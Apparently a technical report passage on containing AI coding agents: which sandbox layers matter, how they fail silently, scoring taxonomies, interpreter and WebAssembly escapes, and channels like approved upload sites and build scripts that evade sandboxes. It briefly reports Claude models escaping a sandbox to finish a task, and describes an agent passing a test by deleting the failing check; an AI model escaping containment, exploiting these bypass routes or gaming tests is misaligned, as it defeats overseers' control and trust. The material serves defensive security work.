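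Removing any one layer does not let attempts (a), (b) or (c) through. But a harness running under the developer's account usually can't load an AppArmor profile, so on many laptops only Landlock and bubblewrap block these attempts. If they are missing too, the remaining two layers stop none of the three.

Su and Wen's guarantee assumed a sound kernel and set three conditions on file and network access: writes(P) ⊆ W, reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ P_ro and net(P) = ∅. Each missing layer affects different parts of the guarantee.

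### Without the capability drop

On the laptop, all three lines still hold. The developer's shell has no capabilities, so the argument needs only one new assumption, that no setuid program on the machine will misuse its privileges on the agent's behalf. The no_new_privs flag removes the need for that assumption, and an ordinary harness must set it anyway to use seccomp and Landlock.

A container that runs as root depends much more on this layer. With CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, file permissions no longer restrict the process, so the line about reads holds only if mounts or MAC block access to other files. With CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the process may be able to undo those mounts. Both lines about files then depend on a MAC policy or on a seccomp filter stricter than Docker's default.

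The argument also holds only if the kernel code that each remaining capability makes reachable has no exploitable flaw. That is a strong assumption, since seven of the exploits in Lin and colleagues' study began to work once the container had CAP_NET_ADMIN.

An administrator who can't remove a container's capabilities can instead use a user namespace to map the container's root to an ordinary user on the host. An AppArmor profile that grants no capabilities also works, because AppArmor then blocks the process from using the ones it has.

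### Without seccomp

Removing seccomp doesn't affect the lines about files, because seccomp never enforced them. The network line also holds, as long as the process has an empty network namespace. The sandbox loses the most protection against attempt (d), because the process can now make any system call the kernel offers. The guarantee then holds only against a process that doesn't exploit the kernel, so it covers mistakes better than attacks.

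Without Claude Code's optional seccomp filter, a sandboxed process can also connect to sockets that appear as files. On WSL2, according to Anthropic, this lets a sandboxed command start a Windows program that runs outside the sandbox, because WSL passes the launch request to Windows through such a socket. The claim about writes doesn't cover changes made by that program or through Docker's socket.

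Leaving the sockets out of the sandbox's file tree fixes this without seccomp, and Landlock has been able to refuse the connections since Linux 7.1. For attempt (d), AppArmor or SELinux can refuse unusual socket families, and an administrator can remove kernel modules that nobody needs. The strongest substitute is gVisor or a microVM. With either, the argument no longer assumes that the host kernel's whole system call interface is free of flaws.

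### Without SELinux or AppArmor

If Landlock, bubblewrap and seccomp all work, removing AppArmor doesn't change the results for (a), (b) and (c), but it removes the second check on them. If a developer shares the whole home directory with a container by mistake, SELinux no longer protects the SSH key, and only a Landlock ruleset might. The argument now also depends on whoever configured the launcher having made no such mistake.

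The argument also depends on seccomp being able to recognise every route to a forbidden kernel feature. Copy Fail showed that Docker's default filter can't do this, so a filter for a host without MAC should block all 32-bit system calls and io_uring.

Landlock is the closest substitute for SELinux, but it doesn't replace SELinux's categories. Without them, the claim that agent A can't read agent B's files on a shared server depends on keeping their file trees separate and on nobody mounting the wrong directory into one of them. A separate microVM for each customer supports that claim better.

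### Without Landlock or namespaces

If an AppArmor profile like the one above is active, the three lines still hold. If it isn't, the two file lines have to be removed, because neither capabilities nor seccomp can distinguish /work from the home directory.

The network line can still hold in a narrower form. A seccomp filter can refuse all internet sockets, but we must then assume that the harness passes the process no open connection and that no local service will forward its traffic. Attempts (a) and (b) both succeed, and the remaining claim is only that the process can't open internet connections of its own, gain privileges through a setuid program or use certain system calls.

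Running the agent under a separate user account restores much of the missing protection. For example, the developer's SSH key is normally readable only by its owner, so the agent's account can't read it. An administrator has to create the account once and give it access to /work.

A container can also take the place of a missing layer. OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details*, from an older version of the Codex documentation, warns that Codex's sandbox may not work inside Docker if the host or container doesn't support Landlock and seccomp. It advises configuring the container itself to provide the guarantees the user wants. The argument then concerns everything in the container, including the harness, its settings and its access tokens, any of which a command may read or alter.

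Keeping secrets out of the sandbox helps in every configuration. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a password or access token. A proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value into requests to hosts the user has approved. A command that prints its environment reveals only the placeholder, although it can still use the credential at those hosts.

A sandbox can also lose only half of this layer. Claude Code has a setting that turns off its file restrictions but keeps its network restrictions. Anthropic warns that a command can then write to shell startup files or to Claude Code's own settings, and so widen its access on the next run. Attempt (b) in one run can therefore make attempt (c) succeed in a later one. With only network restrictions, the claim net(P) = ∅ is safe for one run on a machine discarded afterwards, but not for a laptop in daily use.

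### Why counting layers misleads

Suppose the tool process must have no internet access, and three layers enforce this: a seccomp filter that blocks internet sockets, the AppArmor profile, and an empty network namespace. The probabilities below are assumed, to show how the arithmetic works.

Let each layer fail 5 percent of the time, through a wrong setting or a flaw of its own. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125 percent. Now let there be a 1 percent chance that the process can reach a kernel flaw that defeats all three, a common-cause failure. With q for the chance of that flaw, p for the chance that one layer fails and n for the number of layers:

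failure = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

| Assumed situation | q | n | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared flaw | 0 | 3 | 0.0125% |
| Three layers with a shared flaw | 1% | 3 | 1.01% |
| A fourth layer added | 1% | 4 | 1.00% |
| MAC removed | 1% | 2 | 1.25% |
| MAC removed, and the flaw becomes easier to reach | 2% | 2 | 2.2% |
| Seccomp removed, and the flaw becomes easier to reach | 4% | 2 | 4.2% |

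The shared flaw makes failure about 80 times as likely as in the first row. A fourth layer barely helps, because it doesn't address the flaw. Halving the chance of reaching the flaw would cut the total chance of failure to about 0.51 percent.

The last rows all describe a host with two layers, but the chance of failure ranges from 1.25 to 4.2 percent. Removing seccomp adds the most risk because the example assumes that the filter had been keeping the process away from most of the flawed code. Removing MAC appears to add little risk in the fourth row only because that row gives MAC no such role. AppArmor and SELinux can also block access to kernel interfaces, as they did for Copy Fail, so the fifth row may be more accurate for a well-written policy.

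A layer also helps only against attacks it can stop. The seccomp filter never stops attempt (a), reading the SSH key, so the three-layer host is as likely to fail against it as a host with only AppArmor and the file tree. That probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 1.25 percent.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real sandbox, and some of them aren't really rates. A wrong setting stays wrong until somebody corrects it, so "5 percent" may mean that one host in twenty is exposed in every session. The chance of reaching a flaw also grows with the effort put into looking for it, and Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. The calculation is useful for comparing configurations, but its results shouldn't be used as estimates in a containment argument.

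### Layers that disappear quietly

A removed layer is easiest to account for when someone removed it on purpose. Often a layer is absent although the configuration names it.

A launcher that applies whatever Landlock restrictions the kernel supports will start normally on an old kernel, but with a weaker sandbox. AppArmor or SELinux may be loaded but still in learning mode.

A launcher may also skip a step that fails. *linux sandbox* records a change to Codex, whose setup had been failing on hosts that deny user namespaces to ordinary programs. After the change, Codex skipped its read-only mounts on those hosts, treated that step as successful, and continued with Landlock. This was reasonable, since Landlock alone is better than no sandbox, but a containment argument that relied on the mounts would have been wrong on those hosts.

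In a container where bubblewrap can't mount /proc, every command Claude Code tries to run in its sandbox fails. That is safe, but Claude may then ask to retry the command outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, the retry runs without a prompt if the user has chosen the mode that bypasses permission prompts, or if an existing rule allows the command, even if the user wrote that rule with sandboxed commands in mind.

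In early 2026, users of the coding tool Cursor reported in the forum thread *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session* that the sandbox worked in the editor but not in the command-line agent on the same Mac. The agent fell back to a list of permitted commands. One user reported that an update fixed the problem, but another still had it after installing the same version.

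Cursor at least displayed a message, but in an unattended session there may be nobody to read it. Apache Magpie, a framework for running agents on software projects, adds a status line that shows whether the sandbox is on and a hook that warns when a command bypasses it. These help a developer who is watching the screen, but during unattended work the program should stop instead.

### Refusing to start or carrying on

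Claude Code fails open by default, running commands unsandboxed when its sandbox can't start. With the setting `failIfUnavailable`, it exits at startup instead.

Sandlock always fails closed. Wang and Zheng made it refuse to run below Landlock version 6 (Linux 6.12) so that it never silently applies a weaker policy. It also has a command that reports which features a host supports, so an administrator can check before an agent needs them.

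Failing closed can leave a developer with less protection. Ubuntu 24.04 first shipped with Linux 6.8, and a machine still on that kernel can't run Sandlock. A developer who needs to finish some work may then run the agent with no sandbox, which is worse than running it under an older Landlock. Claude Code doesn't fail closed by default, so the developer can keep working. That is defensible for someone who reads and approves each command, but it is a bad default for unattended work, where the sandbox may be the only thing protecting the developer's files from a mistake.

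`failIfUnavailable` applies only when the sandbox can't start. Claude can still retry a failed command outside the sandbox unless `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is set to false, and commands on the user's exclusion list still run unsandboxed. The seccomp filter for Unix sockets is treated as optional, so Claude Code should start without it even when `failIfUnavailable` is set. An organisation that relies on that filter has to check for it separately.

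The same feature can fail closed under one fault and open under another. Claude Code's credential placeholders need a proxy that can read encrypted requests. If the user hasn't configured that, the placeholder goes to the server unchanged and the login fails without exposing the secret. But if the user gives a pattern for finding the secret in a file and it matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the file unmasked, so commands can read the secret. Anthropic recommends blocking the file entirely if the pattern might miss. Anyone making a containment argument therefore has to specify what happens under each fault, not just record that a tool "fails closed".

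### Checking that a layer is active

A good test checks that forbidden actions fail and permitted actions succeed. Without the permitted actions, a sandbox so broken that no command runs would pass. The tool process should attempt the actions itself, using dummy files instead of real secrets.

| Attempt by the tool process | Expected result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Read a dummy file beside the SSH key | Fails | "No such file or directory" if bubblewrap hides it; "permission denied" from AppArmor or Landlock |
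| Create a file in the home directory | Fails | "Read-only file system" from bubblewrap; "permission denied" from AppArmor or Landlock |
| Connect to a test server | Fails | "Network is unreachable" in an empty network namespace |
| Create a user namespace | Fails | "Operation not permitted" from seccomp |
| Change a file in /work and run the tests | Succeeds | |

The error matters because an attempt can fail for a reason unrelated to the sandbox, such as the test server being down. Running the same attempts outside the sandbox, where they should succeed, rules this out. Lecture slides from UT Austin similarly suggest that the supervisor return a record of how each sandboxed job ended, so that nobody mistakes a job killed at its memory limit for a failing test suite.

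Anthropic's documentation includes a similar test for Claude Code and warns of two ways it can check the wrong process. Commands typed at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so the user has to ask Claude to run them. The user should also decline if Claude offers to retry a failed command unsandboxed.

When several layers forbid the same action, a failed attempt shows only that at least one of them works. To check AppArmor by itself, someone has to turn off bubblewrap and Landlock on a disposable machine and repeat the attempt there. The same method can test each row of the second table in this section.

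The kernel's own records help with layers that are hard to test by trying. These lines from a process's status file under /proc describe a process with no capabilities, with no_new_privs, and with an active seccomp filter:

```text
CapPrm:      0000000000000000
CapEff:      0000000000000000
NoNewPrivs:  1
Seccomp:     2
```

Another file, attr/current in the same process's /proc directory, gives the AppArmor profile and its mode. On the laptop it should contain "agent-tool (enforce)". If the mode is "(complain)", AppArmor is only logging. A program outside the sandbox should read these files, because a hostile tool process could report false contents.

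The tests need repeating after every update to the kernel, the container software or the agent, because an update can change the effect of the same settings. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, for instance, a project's settings file could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had disabled them. Before 2.1.284, Claude Code's network proxy would connect to a service on the user's own machine if a permitted hostname pointed there. Both updates made the sandbox stricter, so results from tests of these points on older versions no longer apply.

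Like Sandlock's ten checks, these tests don't measure resistance to an attacker.

### The agent sandbox taxonomy's scale from 0 to 4

A standard score would make it easier to compare hosts with different layers. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which dates from March 2026, proposes one. It rates seven parts of a sandbox separately: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each gets a strength from 0 to 4, along with a second score for how fine the control is. A copy of the scoring guide, published by aliathiullah, in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the strengths:

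| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Full network access |
| 1 | The confined process can ignore or bypass the restriction | Proxy settings in environment variables |
| 2 | A separate program enforces it, and an operator can change it | A proxy that intercepts all traffic |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can weaken it during the session | Landlock, seccomp |
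| 4 | The resource isn't there, or hardware separates it | No network device; a microVM |

The line between 1 and 2 is the most valuable part because it separates real confinement from restrictions that depend on the confined program's cooperation, such as those in the early Codex prototype on Windows. The separate scores also make it easier to see the common mistake of putting an agent in a strong virtual machine with an open network and real passwords.

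The scale is much less useful for judging how much protection is lost when a layer is missing, because capabilities, seccomp, MAC and namespaces don't have their own scores. The guide gives a strength of 3 to a sandbox that combines namespaces with seccomp or Landlock, so one that loses its seccomp filter but keeps Landlock still gets a 3. gVisor also gets a 3, although it would have kept Copy Fail's code out of reach and Docker's default filter didn't. Another rule reserves scores of 3 and above for products such as gVisor and Firecracker unless the documentation gives details, so two careful people could score the same container differently. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, lists plain namespaces under 3, while the guide gives them a 2.

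MAC fits the scale badly. An administrator can change an AppArmor or SELinux policy while an agent runs, so by the definitions MAC would be a 2, but confining the agent depends on whether the agent itself can change the policy.

The published scores describe products in their best configuration. The guide scores a protection that is off by default as though the user had turned it on, and adds a note. So Claude Code gets a 3 for isolation, files and network, even though its sandbox is off until the user enables it. The guide also caps the strength at 1 if there is a way out of the sandbox, and Claude Code has one unless somebody disables unsandboxed retries. On a laptop without bubblewrap, Claude Code would deserve a 0 for all three.

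The taxonomy scores a combination of products by taking the higher strength for each part, which assumes that the products work together. georgebuilds gives the example of combining Claude Code with Nono, but on Linux that pairing probably loses a layer. Claude Code's own sandbox uses Bubblewrap, which can't work under the Landlock rules that Nono applies first, so that sandbox would fail. Taking the higher strength also doesn't account for a kernel flaw that defeats both products.

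Nearly all the scores come from documentation, as TechRadar points out, but the taxonomy does supply a test program, ast-probe, that runs inside a sandbox and scores what it finds. It would detect that bubblewrap was missing. However, it can mistake some virtual machines for a bare host, and it can't detect an AppArmor or SELinux policy that lets a process open a file but refuses the write.

TechRadar tried to score the evaluation environment in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident from public statements but mostly couldn't, because OpenAI hadn't described the environment's isolation, resource limits or file restrictions in enough detail. The seven headings are a good list of questions for a vendor, but the answers need to be more specific than a number. For example, Claude Code scores 3 for its file boundary, yet with its default settings a sandboxed command can still read the SSH key.

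## Can an AI system be contained with no operating-system access controls?

A host may offer none of the layers compared above, perhaps because it runs an old kernel built without them. An AI system can still be contained there if its harness never runs code that the model wrote or can change. The model can then only make requests, and the harness can check each one.

### An agent with three functions

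Suppose the harness for /work gives the model only three typed functions and no shell. A typed function accepts a fixed number of arguments, each of a declared type, such as text.

```text
list_files()                    returns the names of the files in /work
read_file(name)                 returns the contents of one file
replace_text(name, old, new)    replaces a passage in one file
```

When the session starts, the harness lists the ordinary files in /work, leaving out symbolic links and its own settings files. It refuses any name that isn't on the list, so reading the SSH key (attempt a) and changing the shell startup file (attempt b) fail. Connecting to an unknown host (attempt c) fails because no function opens a connection. The model can't choose system calls, so it can reach a flawed kernel interface (attempt d) only if ordinary reads and writes in /work use that interface.

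This check also avoids the race that keeps seccomp from checking paths. The model sends its arguments as text, and the harness checks and uses its own copy, which the model can't change afterwards.

The containment claim is that, during the session, the model can read only the listed files and change only their text. It rests on five assumptions:

1. The harness treats the model's reply as data and never passes any of it to a shell or interpreter.
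2. Nobody can add or replace functions during the session. Pirch and colleagues warn that an add-on can overwrite a helper program, so that the agent runs a substitute for a tool it trusts.
3. Every function checks its arguments on every call. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, propose a firewall that compares each message with a fixed format. They keep it separate from the part of their system that learns what data to share, so a mistake in the learned policy can't switch off the fixed rules.
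4. No function runs code that the model can influence.
5. The permitted actions are harmless in combination. A function for sending messages, for example, would let the model pass on anything it can read.

### How run_tests() breaks the claim

Now suppose the developer adds a function called run_tests(), which takes no arguments that could be checked. The model can use replace_text to change a test file, and run_tests() then runs the changed file with the developer's permissions. Together, the two functions can do whatever a shell can, so attempts (a), (b) and (c) all succeed.

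The problem is more obvious with a shell. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) calls the bash shell a "meta-tool" because a model can use it to install packages and create further tools. Coding agents have shells for the same reason. The agent with three functions can suggest a repair but can't test it.

The claim also holds only during the session. If the developer later runs the repaired tests on the laptop, the model's code runs there with no restrictions.

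### Restricted interpreters

A harness that runs generated code can try to control it through the programming language. A restricted interpreter runs the code inside the harness's own process but withholds dangerous functions, such as those for opening files.

Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for building agents, includes a Python interpreter that checks code against a list of permitted modules and functions. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that in version 1.14.0 code could use permitted modules and functions to get past the checks and run anything on the host. In Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the documentation for version 1.26, the developers state that this interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and direct users with untrusted code to a remote machine.

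In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) explains why such a checker is hard to make tamper-proof. He had spent three years on a sandbox inside CPython, the standard Python interpreter. Python programs can follow links from one object to the functions and variables behind it, and some of those links led to the trusted code. Blocking the function that opens files wasn't enough either, because an unrelated built-in function could also reveal a file's contents.

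Each repair also restricted legitimate programs. Code in the sandbox could no longer delete an entry from a dictionary, a basic Python operation, and Stinner judged the result unusable for anything much more complex than arithmetic. The sandbox's security also depended on more than 126,000 lines of C. He concluded that the whole Python process should run inside an external sandbox.

JavaScript has the same difficulty. The vm2 library intercepts every interaction between untrusted code and the program around it. Its maintainers expect people to keep finding ways out and advise against using it as the only defence. OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) records a complete escape that they fixed in version 3.10.5.

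Monty, a new Python interpreter from the software company Pydantic, avoids sharing Python objects with the host. It is written in Rust and supports only a subset of Python, and the harness controls every request that leaves it. Pydantic offered a bounty to anyone who could extract a secret from Monty, and someone did so in less than 48 hours. The attack worked because Monty's memory manager had freed an object that was still in use, and a small piece of code exempt from Rust's safety checks relied on this never happening.

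Pydantic fixed the flaw. Nobody escaped in the second round, which began at the end of May 2026, according to *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*. This is encouraging, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no flaw remains, as with Anderson's tiger teams. A sponsor of that round pointed out on Pydantic's site that "Embedded also means a sandbox escape is a host compromise." Pydantic has since moved Monty into a separate process, which can run on another machine.

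A restricted interpreter is meant to let code use only the functions it was given. This helps guard against mistakes but is weak against an adversary with hours to search for a way around the interpreter's checks.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction format for programs that run inside another program, called the runtime. Browsers have used it for years. Wasmtime's *Security*, a page in the documentation of a widely used runtime, describes how it confines code:

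- Each program has its own linear memory, a block of bytes numbered from zero. A pointer is a position in this block, and the program can't read or write outside it.
- The program can jump only to destinations that the runtime has checked, and it can't alter the return addresses that control where a function goes next.
- It can't make system calls. It can affect the outside world only through functions that the host program has given it, called imports.

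If generated code needs a file from /work, the harness can supply a function for reading it. The code puts the file's name in linear memory and calls the function. The harness copies the name, checks it against its list and writes the file's contents back into linear memory. The model can then write loops and calculations while the harness controls every effect. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) uses this arrangement for programs that operate web services, where every action must pass through a single import.

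The claim is that the program can change only its own memory and cause only the effects its imports permit. This holds only if both the runtime and the imports are correct.

*Turn* (2026), a programming language for agents, uses small WebAssembly programs to prepare requests to model providers. These programs have no imports, so they can't read credentials or open connections. Each one returns a web address and a placeholder for the credential, and the host replaces the placeholder with the real credential and sends the request. Unless the host also checks the address, a malicious program could have it send the credential to the wrong server.

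Runtimes have flaws too. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports 12 flaws, 11 of which the developers found in three weeks with the help of language models. Two let code escape the sandbox, although neither affected Wasmtime's most widely used compiler on x86-64 processors. Researchers had formally verified the part of the compiler that contained one of these two flaws, but nobody had updated the proof's model after a later change to the code. When the developers updated the model, verification found the same error.

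A runtime can also work correctly but give code too much access through its imports. Pyodide is a version of CPython compiled to WebAssembly, usually run inside a JavaScript program. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, describes research on seven products that restricted Pyodide with rules inside Python. Those rules didn't stop code from reaching the JavaScript program outside, and the damage then depended on that program's permissions. In the automation tool n8n, a user could run commands with the same privileges as n8n itself, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025).

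Grist, a spreadsheet program, had the same problem when it ran Pyodide under Node.js, a JavaScript runtime. According to GCVE (2026), Grist's developers fixed this by running Pyodide under Deno, a runtime with explicit permissions. As a workaround, users could switch from Pyodide to Grist's gVisor-based sandbox.

### What Python loses

An ordinary Python installation can load packages that contain machine code and can start other programs, such as a compiler or Git. A WebAssembly program can't load Linux machine code, so someone has to recompile those packages to WebAssembly. It also can't start a Linux program unless it is given an import that does so, which would undo the confinement.

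In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, Willison (2026) describes compiling MicroPython, a small Python interpreter designed for microcontrollers, into a 362 KB WebAssembly file. He can limit the interpreter's memory and the number of operations it performs, but it includes only a small part of Python's standard library. Willison calls his package an alpha release and doesn't recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk.

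Pyodide supports much more than Monty, which, according to Willison (2026), deliberately omits large parts of CPython. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* notes that Pyodide can install many packages with parts written in C, and proposes running it in the user's browser to keep generated code off the server. Pyodide then runs inside the browser's own sandbox.

These tools suit short calculations and data processing. Some projects' tests would run under Pyodide, but a coding agent that has to build arbitrary projects needs a real Linux system.

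### Filters on command text

A harness can also search a command or program for forbidden patterns before running it. *CodeV* (2025), in which a model writes Python to analyse images, scans the code and blocks it if it contains operations that delete, move or rename files.

A filter that checks the text of commands can miss dangerous ones because different commands can have the same effect. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw's security audit recognised only one way of writing a dangerous call and missed equivalent ones. Even a complete list of equivalents wouldn't be enough, because a command's effect often depends on something outside its text. The command that runs the tests in /work is the same whether the test file checks a calculation or reads the SSH key. If the filter also examined the test file, it would have to predict what the program does, and no method can do that correctly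 for every program.

A filter that permits only a few simple commands, such as printing a listed file, can be reliable, but the agent is then a function-only agent whose functions are written as commands.

Other filters are claimed only to stop the harness from starting commands whose text matches a forbidden pattern. NVIDIA considers such filters largely redundant where the operating system enforces restrictions, though they can help if the sandbox is misconfigured. Like Su and Wen's preliminary filter, they can also catch a mistaken deletion within /work.

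### Approval prompts

A person who approves each command has the same limited view as the filter. People judge context better than pattern matching does, but they also fall into a habit of approving requests, as NVIDIA warns, and Pirch and colleagues expect malicious add-ons to exploit that habit. Neither source measured how often people approve harmful requests, and the 84 percent fall in approval prompts at Anthropic doesn't measure it either.

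Even an attentive person may eventually approve a harmful request if an agent keeps making them. Suppose a developer has a 95 percent chance of rejecting each harmful request, independent of the others. If an agent makes 20 such requests, the chance that the developer approves at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. These numbers are assumed. A real developer might stop the session after the first suspicious request, but might also reject less than 95 percent of harmful requests after approving 50 harmless commands.

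The containment claim is that the harness starts no command without a person's approval. It says nothing about what an approved command does.

Approval prompts are more useful when another mechanism enforces exactly what the person approves. If a proxy prompts for permission to connect to a particular host, the person can see what effect they are approving, and the proxy can block every other host. NVIDIA recommends requiring a new approval each time an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, rather than letting one approval cover repetitions. For the agent's own configuration files, it recommends giving the agent no way to request approval.

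### A disposable machine with nothing to steal

The remaining option is to let the code do what it likes on a machine where it can do little harm. The harness stays on the laptop and keeps its three functions, but run_tests() now works like this:

1. The harness starts a fresh machine from a standard image that already contains the project's dependencies.
2. It copies /work there, without passwords or access tokens.
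3. The machine runs the tests with no network access. A firewall or switch outside the machine enforces this and leaves open only the harness's own channel.
4. The harness collects the test output as plain text.
5. It destroys the machine or restores the original image.

Attempt (a) fails because there is no key to find. Attempt (b) changes a startup file that will soon disappear, and attempt (c) fails because there is no route to the host. Attempt (d) may succeed and give the tests complete control of the machine, but it contains only public software and a copy of the project. The model can't make the laptop run its code, so assumption 4 holds there again.

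Let P be everything that runs on the disposable machine, I its standard image, W′ the copy of /work and R the text that returns to the harness. The containment claim is:

- reads(P) ⊆ I ∪ W′: the code can read only the image and the copied project.
- lasting effects(P) ⊆ R: once the machine is gone, only the returned text remains.

This claim can hold even if the disposable machine's kernel is flawed. But if that machine is virtual, as with a microVM, the claim depends on the software that separates it from its host.

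Cloud services already provide much of this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes E2B, which runs code in a Firecracker microVM that starts in under 200 milliseconds and returns the program's output. Pirch and colleagues restored a virtual machine to a clean snapshot before each attack, so one attack couldn't affect the next.

The harness must still handle the returned text carefully. Hugging Face warns that loading a result stored in Python's pickle format can run code, so its remote executors accept only the safer JSON format by default. Wasmtime's developers point out that text printed to a terminal can contain control sequences that make some terminals run commands, so the harness should remove these sequences. The output may also contain instructions aimed at the model, which stay in the harness's list of messages even after the machine is reset. Zhang and colleagues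 therefore start a new agent for each task and discard it afterwards, along with everything it has read.

### Testing the options against Anderson's requirements

Anderson's three requirements apply to whatever does the checking, whether or not it is part of the kernel.

| Option | Tamper-proof? | Always invoked? | Small enough to analyse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-only agent | Yes, if the model can't change the harness | Yes, because every action is a function call | The functions can be, but the software beneath them isn't |
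| Restricted interpreter | Doubtful, because the code shares the checker's memory | Only if no object or built-in function leads around the checks | Not for CPython; more feasible for a small interpreter |
| WebAssembly | Yes, unless the runtime has a flaw | Yes, if every import checks its arguments | The imports can be; the compiler and runtime are much larger |
| Command-text filter | Yes, if the agent can't edit its rules | No, because it misses what a command does after it starts | The filter is, but the programs it permits aren't |
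| Approval prompt | No, because a misleading request can influence the person | No, for the same reason as the filter | No, because nobody can fully analyse a person's judgement |
| Disposable machine | Yes, if the network block and reset are outside it | Yes, for everything that enters or leaves | Nearly, on a separate computer; a virtual machine adds its host's software |

### Why removal can be stronger than a local sandbox

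A local sandbox has to block every route to the developer's SSH key. Suppose the developer uses bubblewrap but leaves the home directory readable and permits connections to a popular code-hosting site. The key is then safe only if nobody uses that site to receive stolen data, the kernel is sound, and no sockets are exposed. On a disposable machine without the key, a mistake in a file rule can't reveal it. The developer can confirm that the key is absent by listing what the harness copied to the machine, which is easier than listing every route to the key on a laptop.

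The advantage disappears if the machine itself has valuable access. According to Hugging Face's account of the July 2026 intrusion into its systems, quoted by Willison, access to one processing machine led to cloud credentials and several internal clusters. Copying /work unchanged might also copy access tokens, which NVIDIA notes developers often keep in their workspaces.

A disposable machine also can't make the finished repair safe. The developer can keep running the tests there, but the repaired program will eventually run somewhere with real data. Someone has to review the changes first, including any changes to build scripts and hooks, which may run as soon as the developer opens or builds the project.

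## What can none of these layers see?

Suppose the agent makes the failing test in /work pass by deleting the check that failed. It has used ordinary system calls to edit a file it is allowed to edit, and no secret has left the machine. Capabilities, seccomp, MAC, Landlock and a second kernel all allow this, because they control whether a process may write to the file and don't check whether the edit fixes anything.

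Deleting a check does limited harm, and a reviewer may notice the deletion. Permitted actions can do more damage when the agent can use an approved website, a password or access token, or a file that someone will run later.

### An approved site that accepts uploads

The agent needs packages, so the developer lets it connect to a code-hosting site. Claude Code handles this with a proxy outside the sandbox, which has a list of approved domains. A connection goes like this:

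1. The tool process names the host it wants to reach.
2. The proxy looks for the name on its list and either refuses or opens the connection.
3. The process and the site agree on encryption between themselves. From then on, the proxy passes along data it can't read.

The proxy can record the host, the time and the amount of data, but it can't distinguish downloading a library from uploading the project's source code to somebody else's account on the same site. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to let data out. It also warns that code may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list, because the proxy relies on the hostname the process supplied.

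A stricter proxy decrypts the traffic by setting up one encrypted connection with the process and another with the site. It can then allow downloads from one repository and block uploads. The administrator has to install the proxy's certificate inside the sandbox, or programs will reject the connection. The proxy also has access to every password and document that passes through it, so it needs protection of its own.

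Even these rules only narrow the channel, because the process still chooses what to download. A choice among 1,024 packages can convey up to 10 bits to anyone who can read the site's records. An organisation can avoid this by running its own copy of the package site, whose records outsiders can't read. OpenAI had such a service in July 2026.

### A token for forty repositories

Suppose the agent also has to upload its repair, and the developer's access token is valid for all forty of their repositories. Anthropic recommends credential injection, which means keeping the token outside the sandbox and letting a proxy add it to requests, as with Claude Code's credential placeholders. The agent then can't use the token after the session ends.

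A harness can do this in two ways. It can give the agent a custom tool, such as a function that uploads one branch, and have a service outside the sandbox make the authenticated request. This needs no decryption, and the agent can perform only the operations the tool's author implemented. Or it can use a decrypting proxy that adds the token to any request for an approved host. That works with ordinary programs such as Git, but the agent can make every request the token permits.

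Injection hides the token from the agent without limiting what the token can do. If the proxy adds it to every request for the site, the agent can damage the other 39 repositories as easily as if it held the token. The developer needs a token that covers one repository and expires within a few hours, or proxy rules that refuse requests for the other repositories. Even then, the agent can upload a bad change to the right repository, so somebody has to review the change before anyone uses it.

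### A file that runs outside the sandbox

The agent may write anywhere in /work, including the project's build script. Suppose it adds a line that reads the SSH key. Inside the sandbox, the line fails because the key isn't there. But when the developer later builds the project in an ordinary terminal, the line runs with the developer's permissions.

Su and Wen's guarantee that writes(P) ⊆ W holds throughout, because the developer's build isn't part of P. Attempts (a), (b) and (c) can therefore all succeed through that build a day later without breaking the guarantee.

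An AppArmor profile or a bubblewrap mount can make some of these files read-only, including the settings of the agent, the editor and Git inside /work. But each new development tool may add another file that runs automatically, and the code that the agent is supposed to repair must stay writable. The developer can also run the build in a sandbox until someone has reviewed the changes. This is safer than relying on read-only files, but it only postpones the problem if the reviewer misses the harmful line.

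### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents. It chose them to stop the most serious attacks that injected instructions can cause. The last column shows which of the problems above each control leaves unsolved.

| Mandatory control | NVIDIA's reason | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections except to approved places | Without a further exploit, an attacker can't steal data or control the machine remotely | Uploads to an approved place |
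| Block writes outside the workspace | Some files there run automatically, some settings can redirect data, and a false copy of a program such as Python can survive the session | Workspace files that run later |
| Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are | Hooks and helper programs often run outside the sandbox, and a harmful file in a repository affects everyone who copies it | Build scripts and the project's own code |

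NVIDIA recommends enforcing these in tiers. An organisation first lists files that the agent may never access, even if someone approves the request. The agent may then read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. Next, the organisation allows specific exceptions, such as reading one key that a task needs. Everything else requires approval each time. NVIDIA also recommends restricting which servers the agent can use to look up domain names, because a lookup can carry data out.

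Its recommended controls include confining the whole editor and its helper programs, giving the sandbox its own kernel, using credential injection, and clearing out old sandboxes so that code and secrets don't accumulate in them.

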